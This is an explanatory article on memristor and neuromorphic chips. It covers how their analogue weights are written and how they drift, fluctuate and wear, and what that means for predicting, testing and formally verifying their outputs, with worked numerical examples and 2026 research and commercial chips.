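# Neuromorphic and memristor hardware that adapts in operation: how its state changes and how far its outputs can be predicted and verified

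## What memristors and neuromorphic chips are

Neuromorphic chips are designed to follow features of the brain, such as communicating by brief electrical pulses or keeping memory in the same place as computing. Memristors are electronic devices whose resistance depends on the voltage or current they received in the past. The two are often used together because a memristor's resistance can represent a weight, the strength of one connection in a neural network. An ordinary processor stores each weight as a binary number that stays the same until a program overwrites it. A memristor's resistance changes with time, heat, reading and wear even when no program overwrites it, and some chips are designed to change it as they learn. The same chip can therefore give different outputs for the same input months apart, so engineers who want to rely on it need a way to predict, test or prove what it will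 do.

The main reason to accept this trouble is to save energy. A conventional computer keeps its processor and memory apart and moves data between them. *Memristors* (2020), a review of the field, identifies the time and energy spent on memory access as a key bottleneck, above all for artificial intelligence. In-memory computing avoids much of this data movement by doing some calculations inside the memory itself.

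### The memristor

The idea of storing a weight in an adjustable resistor is older than the word "memristor". Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* lists a technical report from October 1960 on an adaptive artificial neuron, the Adaline, built with chemical "memistors" (without the first "r"). Widrow's memistor was a three-terminal electroplating cell. A direct plating current of a few milliamperes through one terminal changed the resistance between the other two from about 100 ohms to 1 ohm in roughly ten seconds. An alternating current read the stored weight without changing it.

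Leon Chua arrived at the memristor in 1971 from circuit theory. Circuits have four basic quantities: voltage, current, charge and flux linkage (the voltage added up over time). The resistor, the capacitor and the inductor each tie two of these together, and Chua argued from symmetry that a fourth element should tie flux linkage φ to charge q. Its defining property, the memristance, is M(q) = dφ/dq. Since voltage is the rate of change of flux linkage and current the rate of change of charge, this amounts to

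v = M(q) · i,

which is Ohm's law with a resistance that depends on how much charge has already flowed. If M is constant, the element is an ordinary resistor. If no current flows, q stays put and so does the resistance, and that is the memory.

The memristor remained theoretical for decades. In 2008, Strukov, Snider and colleagues at Hewlett-Packard presented what they described as the first physical example and the first useful physical model of one, in *The missing memristor found*. They explained the electrical behaviour of a thin film of titanium dioxide by the movement of charged atoms inside it.

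Researchers still disagree about whether such films are memristors in Chua's strict sense, and the dispute matters for predictability. Massimiliano Di Ventra and Yuriy Pershin argued in 2013 that a device whose state depended only on its past current could not protect that state against thermal noise, which would change it at random. Real devices hold their state because energy barriers separate one state from the next, and crossing a barrier is partly random. Two devices with the same history of pulses can therefore end up with different resistances, so a complete record of the pulses does not determine a device's exact state.

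Engineers mostly use the word in a wider sense, which covers resistive memory (a conducting path grows and shrinks in an oxide) and phase-change memory (a material switches between glassy and crystalline). The definition in the Chua Memristor Center's *About Memristors* fits this wider use. It has two parts, which one can write as

dx/dt = f(x, v) and i = G(x, v) · v.

Here x is the internal state, for instance the width of the conducting path, and G is the conductance, the inverse of resistance. The left-hand equation describes how the state changes under a voltage, and the right-hand one describes how much current flows in a given state. Reading a device means applying a voltage so small that f is close to zero, though rarely exactly zero.

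### The crossbar, with numbers

Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying a list of inputs by a table of weights. A crossbar does this with a grid of wires in which a memristor joins each row to each column. Voltages enter along the rows, and currents leave along the columns. The current through each memristor is its conductance times the voltage across it (Ohm's law), and the currents that meet on a column wire add up (Kirchhoff's current law). An amplifier at the end of each column holds the wire near zero volts, so that the full row voltage falls across every memristor in the row.

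Take two rows at 0.2 and 0.1 volts and four devices, with conductances in microsiemens (µS) and currents in microamperes (µA):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 V | 100 µS gives 20 µA | 300 µS gives 60 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.1 V | 400 µS gives 40 µA | 50 µS gives 5 µA |
| Sum on the column | 60 µA | 65 µA |

The array does four multiplications and two additions in one physical step, and a larger array would also take one step. The conductances in this example are realistic, since the chip in *Analog neural network–based wireless receiver* uses about 255 levels between 2.55 and 650 µS, or about 2.55 µS apart if evenly spaced. Converters around that chip's arrays turn stored digital inputs into voltages and output currents back into digital numbers, so even an "analogue" chip of this type is partly digital.

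A conductance cannot be negative, but about half the weights in a typical network are. Designers usually solve this with a differential pair, two devices that store one weight as the difference between their conductances. If the two columns above form such pairs, with column 2 subtracted from column 1, row 1 has a weight of 100 − 300 = −200 µS and row 2 has a weight of 400 − 50 = +350 µS. Subtracting the column currents gives an output of 60 − 65 = −5 µA, the same result as multiplying the input voltages by these weights and adding: 0.2 × (−200) + 0.1 × 350 = −5.

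Subtracting the column currents makes the output sensitive to uneven changes in the devices, because the 5 µA difference is small compared with either current. If the 300 µS device loses a tenth of its conductance and the others stay the same, column 2 falls to 59 µA and the output changes from −5 µA to +1 µA. This flips the decision if the network decides by the sign. If all four devices lose a tenth together, the output only shrinks to −4.5 µA and the decision stays the same.

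### Spiking networks, and three labels that overlap

The units in a spiking neural network send each other brief pulses instead of the numbers used in most networks, and the timing of the pulses carries information. In a common model, each unit keeps a running total. At each time step, the total shrinks by a fixed factor, and the unit adds the weights of any incoming pulses. If the total reaches a threshold, the unit sends a pulse and resets.

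With a threshold of 1, a weight of 0.4 and a leak factor of 0.9 per step, three pulses in consecutive steps bring the total to 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.084, and the unit fires. If the pulses come five steps apart, the total never exceeds 0.977 and the unit doesn't fire. With a weight of 0.41, it fires on the thirteenth pulse. A 2.5% increase in one weight is therefore enough to produce a spike, which may set off further spikes downstream.

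"Neuromorphic" describes what a chip's design imitates, "analogue" how the chip represents quantities, and "memristive" which device holds the weights. People often conflate these terms, and reviews such as *Analysis and Applications of Neuromorphic Memristors in Artificial Intelligence Computing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treat the combination as a field of its own, but a chip can have some of these properties without the others. IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip is neuromorphic and spiking, but fully digital. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, has analogue neurons but keeps its weights in ordinary digital memory and has no memristors. A memristor crossbar that runs an image classifier is analogue and memristive, but need not produce spikes. Where the weights are stored and what can change them matter more for predictability than these labels do.

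### Three cases

Some chips have **fixed weights in analogue devices**. Engineers train the network in software, write the weights into memristors and then only run the network (inference). The weights still change unintentionally, because conductances drift over time and reading can disturb them.

Other chips carry out **deliberate learning in analogue devices**. Circuits on the chip send pulses that raise or lower conductances according to a learning rule. Drift and disturbance also affect these devices, so an engineer cannot tell from a measured conductance alone how much of a change came from learning and how much from the material.

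In the remaining case, **deliberate learning in digital memory**, a learning rule rewrites binary numbers. Each update is an exact arithmetic step that the chip can log and another computer can repeat. Such a chip may change far more in an hour than a drifting crossbar does in a year, but its state can still be much easier to determine.

### Prediction, testing and formal verification

Predicting an output means calculating it before the chip produces it, using a model of the chip and an estimate of its present state. For the small crossbar above, the predicted output is −5 µA. If the engineer knows the conductances only roughly, the prediction should be a range, or a probability for each possible output.

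Testing means running the physical chip on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with known correct answers, called reference outputs. A pass is evidence about how the chip handles those inputs at the temperature and time of the test. It is weaker evidence about untested inputs, and on a chip whose weights change, it also becomes less reliable over time.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that every behaviour allowed by a stated model satisfies a stated property. Suppose the property is "with inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts, the output is negative", and the model allows each of the four conductances to be off by up to ±3%. The four currents add up to 125 µA, so the output can move by at most 3.75 µA from −5 µA. It therefore stays between −8.75 and −1.25 µA, and the property holds. With a tolerance of 5%, the range is −11.25 to +1.25 µA, so the proof fails. The property is guaranteed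 only for tolerances below 4%. The proof covers every combination of errors within the tolerance, which testing cannot do, but only measurements can establish whether the real devices stay within 3%, and for how long.

The outputs of a conventional digital chip are easier to predict and verify. Its circuits restore every signal to a clean 0 or 1, so small physical differences between chips do not affect the result. A manufacturer can load one file of weights onto a million chips and get exact copies. Runs are repeatable as long as the software keeps the order of operations fixed (large graphics processors sometimes add numbers in varying order, which changes the last digits). An engineer can therefore predict the output by running the file on another machine, apply one chip's test results to the rest, and prove a property once for the file instead of separately for each chip. Physical faults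 can still occur, but they are departures from a well-defined correct behaviour.

| | Exact copies | Repeatable runs | File of the weights in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional digital chip | Yes | Yes, with a fixed order of operations | Yes |
| Fixed weights in analogue devices | Close, never exact | Close, and less so as the devices drift | The file holds the targets; the devices hold something near them |
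| Learning in analogue devices | No; copies also diverge as they learn | No; a run can change the state | Only a noisy reading, out of date after the next update |
| Learning in digital memory | Yes, from any saved state | Yes, with a log of inputs, their timing and any random numbers | Yes, a new one after each update |

The last row assumes that the rest of the chip is also digital. On BrainScaleS-2, the file of weights is exact, but the neurons that use them are analogue circuits whose noise can affect what the chip learns.

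### What is built and sold in 2026

Commercial work on memristor computing in 2026 focuses largely on inference. TetraMem, a Californian start-up founded in 2018, is one example. *Multi-diseases detection with memristive system on chip* (2024) describes its MX100 chip, which has ten processing units built around arrays of 256 by 256 memristors, with a transistor beside each memristor to control access to it. TetraMem has since announced two chips for voice, wearables and always-on sensors, the MLX200 and MLX201, and expected to start supplying samples for evaluation in the second half of 2026.

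In October TetraMem (2026) announced the tape-out of a successor, the MLX300, meaning that the finished design had gone to the factory. According to Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, it holds up to 64 million four-bit weights. Peddie gives its efficiency as more than 50 to 80 trillion operations per second per watt, which is a design target. The MLX200 has already passed validation in silicon.

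A research chip from TetraMem, the memory maker SK hynix and the University of Southern California drew press attention in July 2026. The primary source is a paper in the journal *Advanced Intelligent Systems*, "A Memristor-based In-Memory Computing SoC with Efficient Depthwise Convolution", which TetraMem (2026) named in its 8 July announcement. "SoC" means system-on-chip, and depthwise convolution is an operation in small image networks that needs little computation but that earlier in-memory designs handled badly. In the Korean press article *SK하이닉스, HBM 이후 '메모리 연산' 기술 검증*, 박 (2026) reported that SK hynix contributed the memory devices and manufacturing steps and TetraMem designed the circuits.

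The chip reached 21.3 trillion operations per second per watt at 100 megahertz. It correctly identified whether a person was in an image 80.36% of the time, which 박 describes as similar to the same network in software with four-bit weights. Shilov (2026), in *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*, called the efficiency promising but judged that the team had not demonstrated the chip's full potential. Similar average accuracy is not enough to predict the chip's output for a given image, because the chip and the software could both score about 80% and still disagree about many images.

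Chips that learn in memristors are still at the laboratory stage. *Hafnium-Based Ferroelectric Post-Moore Electronics*, a review of a related memory technology, describes one of the fullest demonstrations, a chip by Zhang and colleagues. Its design, called STELLAR, puts several memristor arrays and all their supporting circuits on one piece of silicon. After three stages of learning on the chip, its accuracy on unseen images of handwritten digits rose from 8.4%, slightly below guessing, to 92.3%. The review reports that it used one thirty-fifth of the energy of a system with a digital accelerator. The result shows that useful learning in analogue devices is possible, but the final accuracy does not show whether a second chip trained the same way would end up with the same weights or make the same mistakes.

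Digital chips that learn are further developed. Since 2021, Intel has supplied outside laboratories with its Loihi 2 research chip, which can update its weights by programmable rules. The Australian company BrainChip has sold its Akida processor since 2022. Akida can learn new categories on the device by changing only the last layer of a network.

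## How a device's state is written and how it changes by itself

Whether a memristor chip learns or only runs a fixed network, its output depends on the physical state of each device. The general memristor equations introduced above are the starting point for both deliberate writing and unwanted changes:

I = G(x, V) · V and dx/dt = f(x, V).

The internal state x may be the width of the conducting path in an oxide device, and it is the size of a glassy region in phase-change memory. Engineers estimate f by fitting a model to many recorded pulses.

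### Why the same pulse has different effects

A pulse of fixed height and length changes the conductance by an amount that depends on the starting state, because f depends on x as well as on V. *Minimizing energy dissipation during programming of resistive switching memory devices* (2025) describes a common model, VTEAM, that shows one reason for this. In VTEAM, x is the insulating share of the switching layer, from 0 to 1. Above a positive threshold voltage, x grows at a rate proportional to 1 − x. Below a negative threshold, it shrinks at a rate proportional to x, and between the thresholds it does not change. If a pulse closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, for example, it moves x from 0 to 0.1, but only from 0.9 to 0.91.

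Heat makes the dependence much steeper, because current warms the device and ions move far more easily in a warm oxide. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) expresses this as

dx/dt ∝ exp(−U / (k(T₀ + R·G·V²))) · sinh(V/V₀),

where U is the energy barrier an ion has to cross, k is Boltzmann's constant, T₀ is the temperature of the surroundings, V₀ is a constant of the device, and R·G·V² is the extra temperature that the current produces. Take a barrier of 1 electronvolt, surroundings at 300 kelvin and a voltage that heats the device by another 300 kelvin (all illustrative). At half the conductance, the same voltage heats the device by only 150 kelvin, and the exponential term is about 600 times smaller.

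Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues (2026), in *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses*, measured how repeated identical pulses of less than 1 volt changed the conductance of 1,189 phase-change cells and 1,268 filamentary cells. In the phase-change cells, conductance rose steeply at first and then levelled off near 190 µS over 10,000 pulses. In the filamentary cells, it fell more linearly from about 90 µS over 5,000 pulses. The average change per pulse was +14.9 nanosiemens (thousandths of a µS) in the phase-change cells and −3.2 nanosiemens in the filamentary cells.

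Individual steps varied widely around those averages. Steps far larger than the average were much more common than they would be in a normal distribution, and the amount of variation differed markedly between devices. Statistics pooled over a thousand devices may therefore describe a particular weight poorly even when they describe the whole chip well.

In an ideal memristor, one could compute the past current from the present state, which *Comparative Analysis of Switching Dynamics in Different Memristor Models* (2019) treats as the cumulative effect of past currents. One can infer little about past pulses from the conductance of a real phase-change cell that has levelled off near 190 µS, because it is almost the same after 6,000 pulses as after 9,000.

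### Writing a filament in an oxide

A filamentary device is a thin layer of oxide between two metal electrodes. *A neuromorphic vision system for open-world visual intelligence* (2026) describes an array in which this layer is 5 nanometres of hafnium oxide. A new device hardly conducts. The first write, called forming, usually takes a stronger pulse than any later write. The pulse drives oxygen out of its normal places in the oxide, leaving vacancies that line up into a conducting filament between the electrodes.

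A reset pulse then lowers the conductance. In the common type of device, this pulse has the opposite polarity to the forming pulse. It heats the filament and moves oxygen back into it, which dissolves the filament's narrowest part. As the conductance falls, the current and heating also fall, which slows the process. A reset is therefore fairly easy to stop partway, at an intermediate conductance.

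A set pulse rebuilds the missing part of the filament and, unlike reset, speeds itself up. A slightly thicker filament carries more current, which produces more heat, which makes the vacancies move faster and thicken the filament further. Unless something limits this feedback, the device jumps to its highest conductance. Designers usually put a transistor in series to cap the current, and the cap largely determines how thick the filament gets. *Engineering the switching kinetics of valence change memory for neuromorphic computing* lists other ways to limit the feedback: pulses shorter than the jump, wider filaments, series resistors, and devices that switch over their whole area without heating. Devices with an added layer of conductive metal oxide can reach intermediate states during set as well as reset, even without a current cap, according to *Analytical Modelling of the Transport in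 Analog Filamentary Conductive-Metal-Oxide/HfOx ReRAM Devices* (2025).

Filaments are so small that chance strongly affects every write. When a filament narrows to atomic dimensions, its conductance changes in steps of about 77.5 µS, the conductance quantum. Many devices in this field work at or near that value, so their current passes through a constriction about one atom wide, and moving a few atoms is enough to change the stored weight.

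Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, avoided set pulses during learning, partly for this reason. They started with thick filaments and only eroded them, using reset pulses below 1 volt. For each of 1,268 devices, they calculated how closely conductance followed the number of pulses. In most devices, conductance fell almost linearly as pulses were added. In a smaller group, the two were almost unrelated, and in some devices conductance tended to rise under pulses meant to lower it.

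### Writing a glass in phase-change memory

Phase-change memory uses an alloy, usually of germanium, antimony and tellurium, that conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass. Heat from the write current switches the alloy between the two states. A cell can be part crystal and part glass, and a larger glassy region lowers its conductance.

To lower the conductance, a short, strong pulse melts the material next to a small electrode. The current then stops so abruptly that the melt freezes as a glass before it can crystallise. A stronger current melts a larger region. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) used 50-nanosecond pulses with 8-nanosecond edges in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*.

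A weaker or more slowly fading pulse raises the conductance by warming the glass, without melting it, until its atoms rearrange into a crystal. This took about 900 nanoseconds in the cells of Syed and colleagues at IBM. Crystallisation accumulates, so each of several weak pulses converts a little more of the glass. A strong pulse instead melts the material, which erases the old arrangement and leaves a new glassy region whose size depends mainly on that pulse. It is therefore easy to raise the conductance in small steps but hard to lower it that way. Dupuis and colleagues only raised conductances, so they lowered a weight by raising the conductance of the other device in its differential pair.

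The cell's shape also affects how accurately one can write it. In IBM's disc-shaped cell, conductance is roughly inversely proportional to the logarithm of the glassy region's radius, so a small error in the radius changes the conductance most when that region is small, near the crystalline end of the range. Measured calculation errors were larger there.

### Electrochemical and ferroelectric devices

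An electrochemical device stores its state as the number of ions that a voltage has pushed into a conducting material. Widrow's plating cell of 1960 was an early device of a related kind. Writing can be very gradual and very slow. *An Ion-Intercalation Memristor for Enabling Full Parallel Writing in Crossbar Networks* (2026) describes a prototype that needed 3.6 volts for 60 seconds per step. Its resistance stayed nearly constant for the next five minutes at zero volts, but over longer periods it drifted back, because the ions sat in shallow energy wells and heat let them diffuse out.

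In a ferroelectric device, a voltage shifts charged atoms slightly to one side within each crystal cell, and they stay there after the voltage ends. No ions need to travel through the device. The direction of the shift affects how well a neighbouring channel or barrier conducts. Small regions of the material, called domains, flip separately, so a weak pulse that flips only some of them gives an intermediate conductance. A very small device has few domains, which limits how finely its conductance can be set.

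### Program-and-verify, and what it costs

The effect of a pulse cannot be predicted exactly, so program-and-verify checks the device after each one. A controller reads the device, compares the reading with the target, sends a small pulse to raise or lower the conductance, and repeats until the reading falls within a tolerance. Syed and colleagues wrote eighteen target conductances ten times each to within 2%, and tightened the tolerance to 1% for their matrix calculations. The hafnium-oxide array in *A neuromorphic vision system for open-world visual intelligence* reached its targets to within 5 µS, about 1.5% of its full range.

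Program-and-verify takes energy and time, and it wears the device. Renaudineau and colleagues report that one program-and-verify update takes 387 picojoules, 460 times the 0.84 picojoules of a single weak reset pulse. The lower figure is for a newer type of device with 30-nanosecond pulses of 0.62 volts. On the larger array the team used for most of its learning experiments, a pulse took 35 picojoules, which reduces the ratio to about 11. Program-and-verify also needs more than 1 volt in these devices, and Dupuis and colleagues list shorter life and poorer retention among its drawbacks. These drawbacks matter little for a chip that receives its weights once, but they may be the largest burden of learning for a chip that updates its weights thousands of times.

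Read noise can also make the controller accept a device that is outside the tolerance. Suppose the device's true conductance is 103 µS, the controller accepts readings from 98 to 102 µS, and each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 µS. About one reading in six will be 102 µS or less, and the controller will then stop. A narrow tolerance is useful only if the noise is smaller than the tolerance, and Syed and colleagues credit the low noise of their cells for the 2% margin. Even a correct reading only shows the device's state at the time of the last check.

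### What changes without a write command

Once writing ends, the device begins to change in several ways. These changes act on different parts of the two equations, which affects what an engineer can do about them.

| Change | What it alters | Time scale | Does it reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | The state x | Seconds to years, ever more slowly | Only by rewriting |
| Relaxation after writing | The state x | Often seconds to hours | Only by rewriting |
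| Read noise | The measured G | Microseconds to hours | Averaging removes part of it |
| Read disturb | The state x | Grows with the number of reads | Only by rewriting |
| Temperature | G at once, and the speed of other changes | Follows the surroundings | The immediate part does |
| Wear | The function f | Thousands to billions of writes | Mostly not |

### Drift

When phase-change material freezes into a glass, its atoms are not in their most stable arrangement, and they go on settling for as long as the glass exists. *Effect of Peierls-like distortions on transport in amorphous phase change devices* links this ageing, which all glasses undergo, to the steady rise in resistance that engineers call drift. The conductance approximately follows a power law:

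G(t) = G(t₀) · (t/t₀)^(−ν).

Here t is the time since writing, t₀ is a reference time and ν (nu) is the drift exponent, which engineers fit to measurements of each device or group of devices. Under this law, every tenfold increase in time multiplies the conductance by the same factor, 10^(−ν). For ν = 0.07 the factor is 0.85, so a device loses 15% of its conductance between 1 and 10 seconds after writing, and 15% of its remaining conductance between 1 and 10 years. A chip left for a day after writing therefore changes much less in the next hour than a freshly written one.

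Differential pairs are sensitive to drift because their two devices rarely have the same exponent. Take a pair at 20 and 15 µS one second after writing, which gives a weight of +5 µS, with illustrative exponents of 0.07 and 0.03:

| Time since writing | First device (µS) | Second device (µS) | Weight (µS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20.0 | 15.0 | +5.0 |
| 1 minute | 15.0 | 13.3 | +1.7 |
| 1 hour | 11.3 | 11.7 | −0.5 |
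| 1 week | 7.9 | 10.1 | −2.2 |
| 1 year | 6.0 | 8.9 | −3.0 |

(The weights come from the unrounded conductances.) The weight passes through zero after about 22 minutes, and the connection then inhibits instead of exciting. Multiplying all of the chip's outputs by a common positive factor cannot fix this, because −3.0 stays negative. If both devices had an exponent of 0.05, each would keep 42% of its conductance after a year. The weight would shrink from 5 to 2.1 µS, and a gain of about 2.4 would restore it. The lasting error therefore comes from the difference between the exponents, and correcting it requires recalibrating or rewriting the pair.

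Cells that drift less make such a reversal far less likely. In *Projected phase-change memory devices*, Koelmans, Sebastian and colleagues (2015) separated how a cell stores its state from how a circuit reads it. In Syed and colleagues' version, a thin carbon film lies alongside the phase-change material. During a read, the current bypasses the glassy region through this film, so the conductance still depends on the size of that region but hardly on its ageing. Fully reset cells had drift exponents up to 20 times lower than those of a conventional design in the same alloy. In a variant with a smaller electrode contact, the median exponent over an array of 64 devices was 0.006. If the power law holds that long, a cell with this exponent keeps about 90% of its one-second conductance after a year. If their exponents differed by only 0.004, the pair in the table would take longer than the age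 of the universe to change sign.

Drift also depends on the material and the write pulse. In *Drift-free memory material for wide-temperature neuromorphic computing*, Tang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) sought to avoid drift by using a different phase-change material. In *Characterization and Programming Algorithm of Phase Change Memory Cells*, Antolini, Franchi Scarselli and colleagues (2021) looked for pulse shapes that reduce drift, noise and differences between cells in commercial memory designed for cars.

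Oxide memory has no glass that ages in this way, and its drift needs a different formula. *VeRA+* (2026) uses a statistical model from IBM's simulation toolkit in which each device's conductance shifts by a random amount. The average shift is 0.089 · log(t) µS and the standard deviation is 0.042 · log(t) + 0.41 µS, with t in seconds. If the logarithm is natural, the average shift after a year is +1.5 µS and the standard deviation is 1.1 µS. Conductance would rise in most devices and fall in roughly one in eleven, so correcting for the average shift would leave much of the error.

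Renaudineau and colleagues measured 3,456 hafnium-oxide devices written with weak resets to conductances between 16 and 100 µS. After 8 days, the conductance of 94.1% of them had shifted by less than 3 µS, and after 90 days this was still true of 90.7%. That is good retention for analogue memory, but about 320 devices had shifted by 3 µS or more by day 90. A 3 µS shift is an error of 3% at 100 µS but nearly 20% at 16 µS.

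### Relaxation after writing

A write pulse moves atoms or ions to places where they would not have gone by themselves. Some return soon after the pulse ends, which is called relaxation. The formula in *VeRA+* may reflect this, because it gives a spread in conductance of 0.41 µS at one second, before the logarithmic term starts to grow.

In the hafnium-oxide devices of *Boosting the Memory Window of Memristive Stacks via Engineered Interfaces* (2025), the conductance had a few preferred values, and any value written between them rapidly slid to the nearest one. Program-and-verify offers little protection against this, because the device passes the check before its conductance shifts. These samples were fragile and often failed after routine measurements, so they are a poor guide to commercial arrays, but they show the mechanism clearly.

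How a device's conductance was written affects how well the device holds it. Renaudineau and colleagues found that states written by a current-capped set drifted markedly more, within hours, than states written by weak resets. They suggest that a set leaves a narrow, newly grown constriction with vacancies still out of balance, while a weak reset only trims an existing filament. If they are right, two devices with the same conductance can later drift to different values. A single number x then does not capture the whole state, and even with a perfect formula for f, reading every conductance on a chip would not be enough to predict how the chip will change.

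### Read noise

Two reads of an unchanged device give slightly different currents. Much of this variation is 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Averaging many quick reads removes the fast part and leaves the slow part, so longer averaging helps less than one might expect. In random telegraph noise, the conductance jumps back and forth between two or more levels. A common explanation is that a defect near the current path captures an electron and later releases it.

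A noise measurement captures only fluctuations that occur within its duration. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) describes reading 16,384 phase-change devices 4,096 times each at intervals of 2.89 microseconds, so one run of samples lasts about 12 milliseconds. The devices had been written days earlier so that drift would not blur the result. Some showed large jumps typical of telegraph noise, which the resulting model leaves out on the grounds that it matters only over much longer times. The model may therefore suit one quick calculation but miss changes between outputs produced hours apart.

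A differential pair increases noise relative to the weight it stores. If the 20 and 15 µS devices above each fluctuate independently by 1%, their difference fluctuates by 0.25 µS, or 5% of the 5 µS weight.

Noise also limits how many values a device can hold. Syed and colleagues treat the number of distinguishable levels as proportional to (G_max − G_min)/σ, where G is conductance and σ combines read noise and drift. Their cell's resistance varies only a little more than tenfold, but it can hold more stable levels than a conventional cell with a thousandfold range because it fluctuates less. Its read noise, relative to the stored conductance, was a quarter of a conventional cell's. In full matrix calculations, the small array achieved more than 5 bits of precision, enough to tell about 32 values apart, while comparable systems typically reach 3 or 4 bits.

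### Read disturb

A read usually applies 0.1 or 0.2 volts, which may move the state slightly. If all reads have the same polarity, these movements add up, unlike noise, which averages out.

Whether a prediction includes this effect depends on the model behind it. In VTEAM a read voltage lies between the two thresholds, where the state does not change at all, so the model rules out read disturb from the start. *Low-Power Control of Resistance Switching Transitions in First-Order Memristors* (2025) uses a model without thresholds:

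dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ_S(V) − x/τ_R(V).

Here x is 1 when the device is fully on, and the set time τ_S and reset time τ_R depend exponentially on the voltage. If each extra 0.1 volts makes setting ten times faster, a read at 0.1 volts changes the state a billion times more slowly than a write at 1 volt. But a chip that reads each device 1,000 times a second does so more than 31 billion times a year. If reads last as long as writes, a year of use has the effect of about 30 unintended write pulses.

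The tenfold figure is illustrative, and real devices vary widely. Renaudineau and colleagues read trained networks repeatedly for 25 hours and found that the way the weights were written also matters.

### Temperature

Temperature acts on a device in two ways. The immediate effect is on conductance, since electrons move through a glass more easily when it is warm. The relation is

G ∝ exp(−E/(kT)),

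with T in kelvin and E an activation energy. Syed and colleagues measured 0.29 electronvolts for the glass in their cells and 0.10 for the carbon film. Across 27 complete cells in the reset state, the average was close to the film's value. With 0.29 electronvolts, warming from 25 to 35 °C raises the conductance by about 44%. With 0.10, it rises by about 13%.

That 13% is more than such a cell would lose to drift in a year at the median exponent of 0.006. When drift is this small, a few warm hours can change the weights more than months of drift. The change reverses when the chip cools, but until then it is uneven across cells, because those with a large glassy region respond more strongly than mostly crystalline ones. A test at one temperature is therefore a poor guide to the weights at another unless it also measures how the cells respond to heat.

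Heat also has a lasting effect. It speeds up the movement of ions and the settling and crystallising of glass, so a hot chip ages faster. Engineers use this to shorten long trials to a few days. The devices mentioned above, with tantalum oxide on hafnium oxide, drifted by less than 4% in 72 hours at 85 °C. Syed and colleagues also found stable conductance at that temperature in two representative states of one device. Using such tests to predict years of ageing at normal temperatures requires a model of how each process speeds up with temperature, and the prediction will be wrong if a different process dominates at normal temperatures.

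### Wear

Drift, relaxation and read disturb change a device's state, but rewriting can restore it. Wear changes the function f, which describes how the device responds to pulses. In phase-change memory, repeated melting can separate the alloy's elements. In oxide devices, repeated switching changes the defects in and around the filament.

Endurance differs greatly between materials. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* lists a million to a billion cycles for hafnium oxide, about a million for titanium oxide, and ten billion to a trillion for tantalum oxide. At one full cycle per second, a million cycles last less than twelve days and a billion last almost 32 years. For IBM's phase-change cell, Syed and colleagues give two numbers for what appears to be the same test: 1 million cycles in the text and more than 100 million in a figure caption. Either would be ample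 for a chip that only runs a fixed network, but a chip that learns all day might last only if the higher number is right.

Devices also change long before they fail. Renaudineau and colleagues put four devices through 1.5 million weak resets, restoring each to a high conductance after every 5,000 pulses. Over time, the same series of pulses lowered conductance more than it had at the start. This "wake-up" was strongest early on and then tended to level off. Four devices are too few to show how much the effect varies, but it makes a chip's learning harder to predict, because a model fitted to a new chip will underestimate its later changes in conductance.

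### States that are meant to fade

Some devices lose their state quickly by design. Yang (2025), in *Drift and diffusive memristors for analog and neuromorphic computing*, distinguishes "diffusive" memristors, which reset themselves at zero voltage as their mobile atoms wander off, from "drift" memristors, which change only when an electric field moves their ions. (This "drift" is a physicist's term for movement in a field. It is almost the opposite of drift in the sense of an unwanted change over time.)

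*A biology-inspired model for the electrical response of solid state memristors* (2024) describes the fading with an equation of the form

τ(V) · dx/dt = x_s(V) − x,

where x_s is the value towards which the state tends at a given voltage and τ is the time this takes. With an illustrative τ of 10 milliseconds, 37% of a disturbance remains after 10 milliseconds and less than 1% after 50.

A fading state keeps a short record of recent inputs, which is useful for processing speech and other signals that change over time. In reservoir computing, a group of such devices turns a recent stretch of signal into many different conductances, and an ordinary trained layer computes the answer from them. Fading also makes the state easier to predict, although individual switching events remain random. An engineer needs to know only the last few time constants of a diffusive device's history, rather than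 the whole history as with a long-lasting device, and a short pause returns the diffusive device to a known starting point.

### A chip that computes with drift

A team led by Yang Yuchao at Peking University has used drift in phase-change memory as part of a calculation. Their paper, "A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors", appeared in *Science* on 2 July 2026. A neural dynamical system combines a neural network with a differential equation. The network calculates how fast something changes, such as the shape of a surface, and a solver adds up the changes in steps. Large steps give inaccurate results and small ones take too long, so a conventional solver keeps estimating its error and adjusting the step size, which requires moving a lot of data in and out of memory.

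In the new chip, a conductance represents the step size. 刁 (2026), in *较GPU提速高达478.18倍，首款毫秒级神经动力学芯片问世*, reported from an interview with Yang that the device's physical evolution searches for a suitable step, which digital circuits would otherwise do by repeated calculation and comparison. In a hypothetical example, a cell with an exponent of 0.07 and an initial step size of 0.100 would fall to 0.085 when the time since writing has grown tenfold, and to 0.072 when it has grown a hundredfold. Maier (2026), in *Turning a Flaw into Feature*, describes a sequence of set, reset and drift, which the chip repeats if the estimated error is still too large. On that account, drift generates step sizes and a separate check determines whether they are accepted. An unusual drift would then mostly add time, and would spoil the result only if the error estimate also failed.

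Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) reports that the computing and drift arrays occupy 0.28 square millimetres and that the chip was 3.82 to 36.27 times faster than specialised digital chips. One iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds. The headline's comparison with the brain refers to this kind of delay, not general ability. The team also reports a speed-up of 50 to 478 times over Nvidia's A100 graphics processor in reconstructing brain surfaces from scans. According to Maier, that comparison combines delays measured on the chip with a simulation of the rest of the system. A complete reconstruction takes less than half a second, according to Chik's *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (2026).

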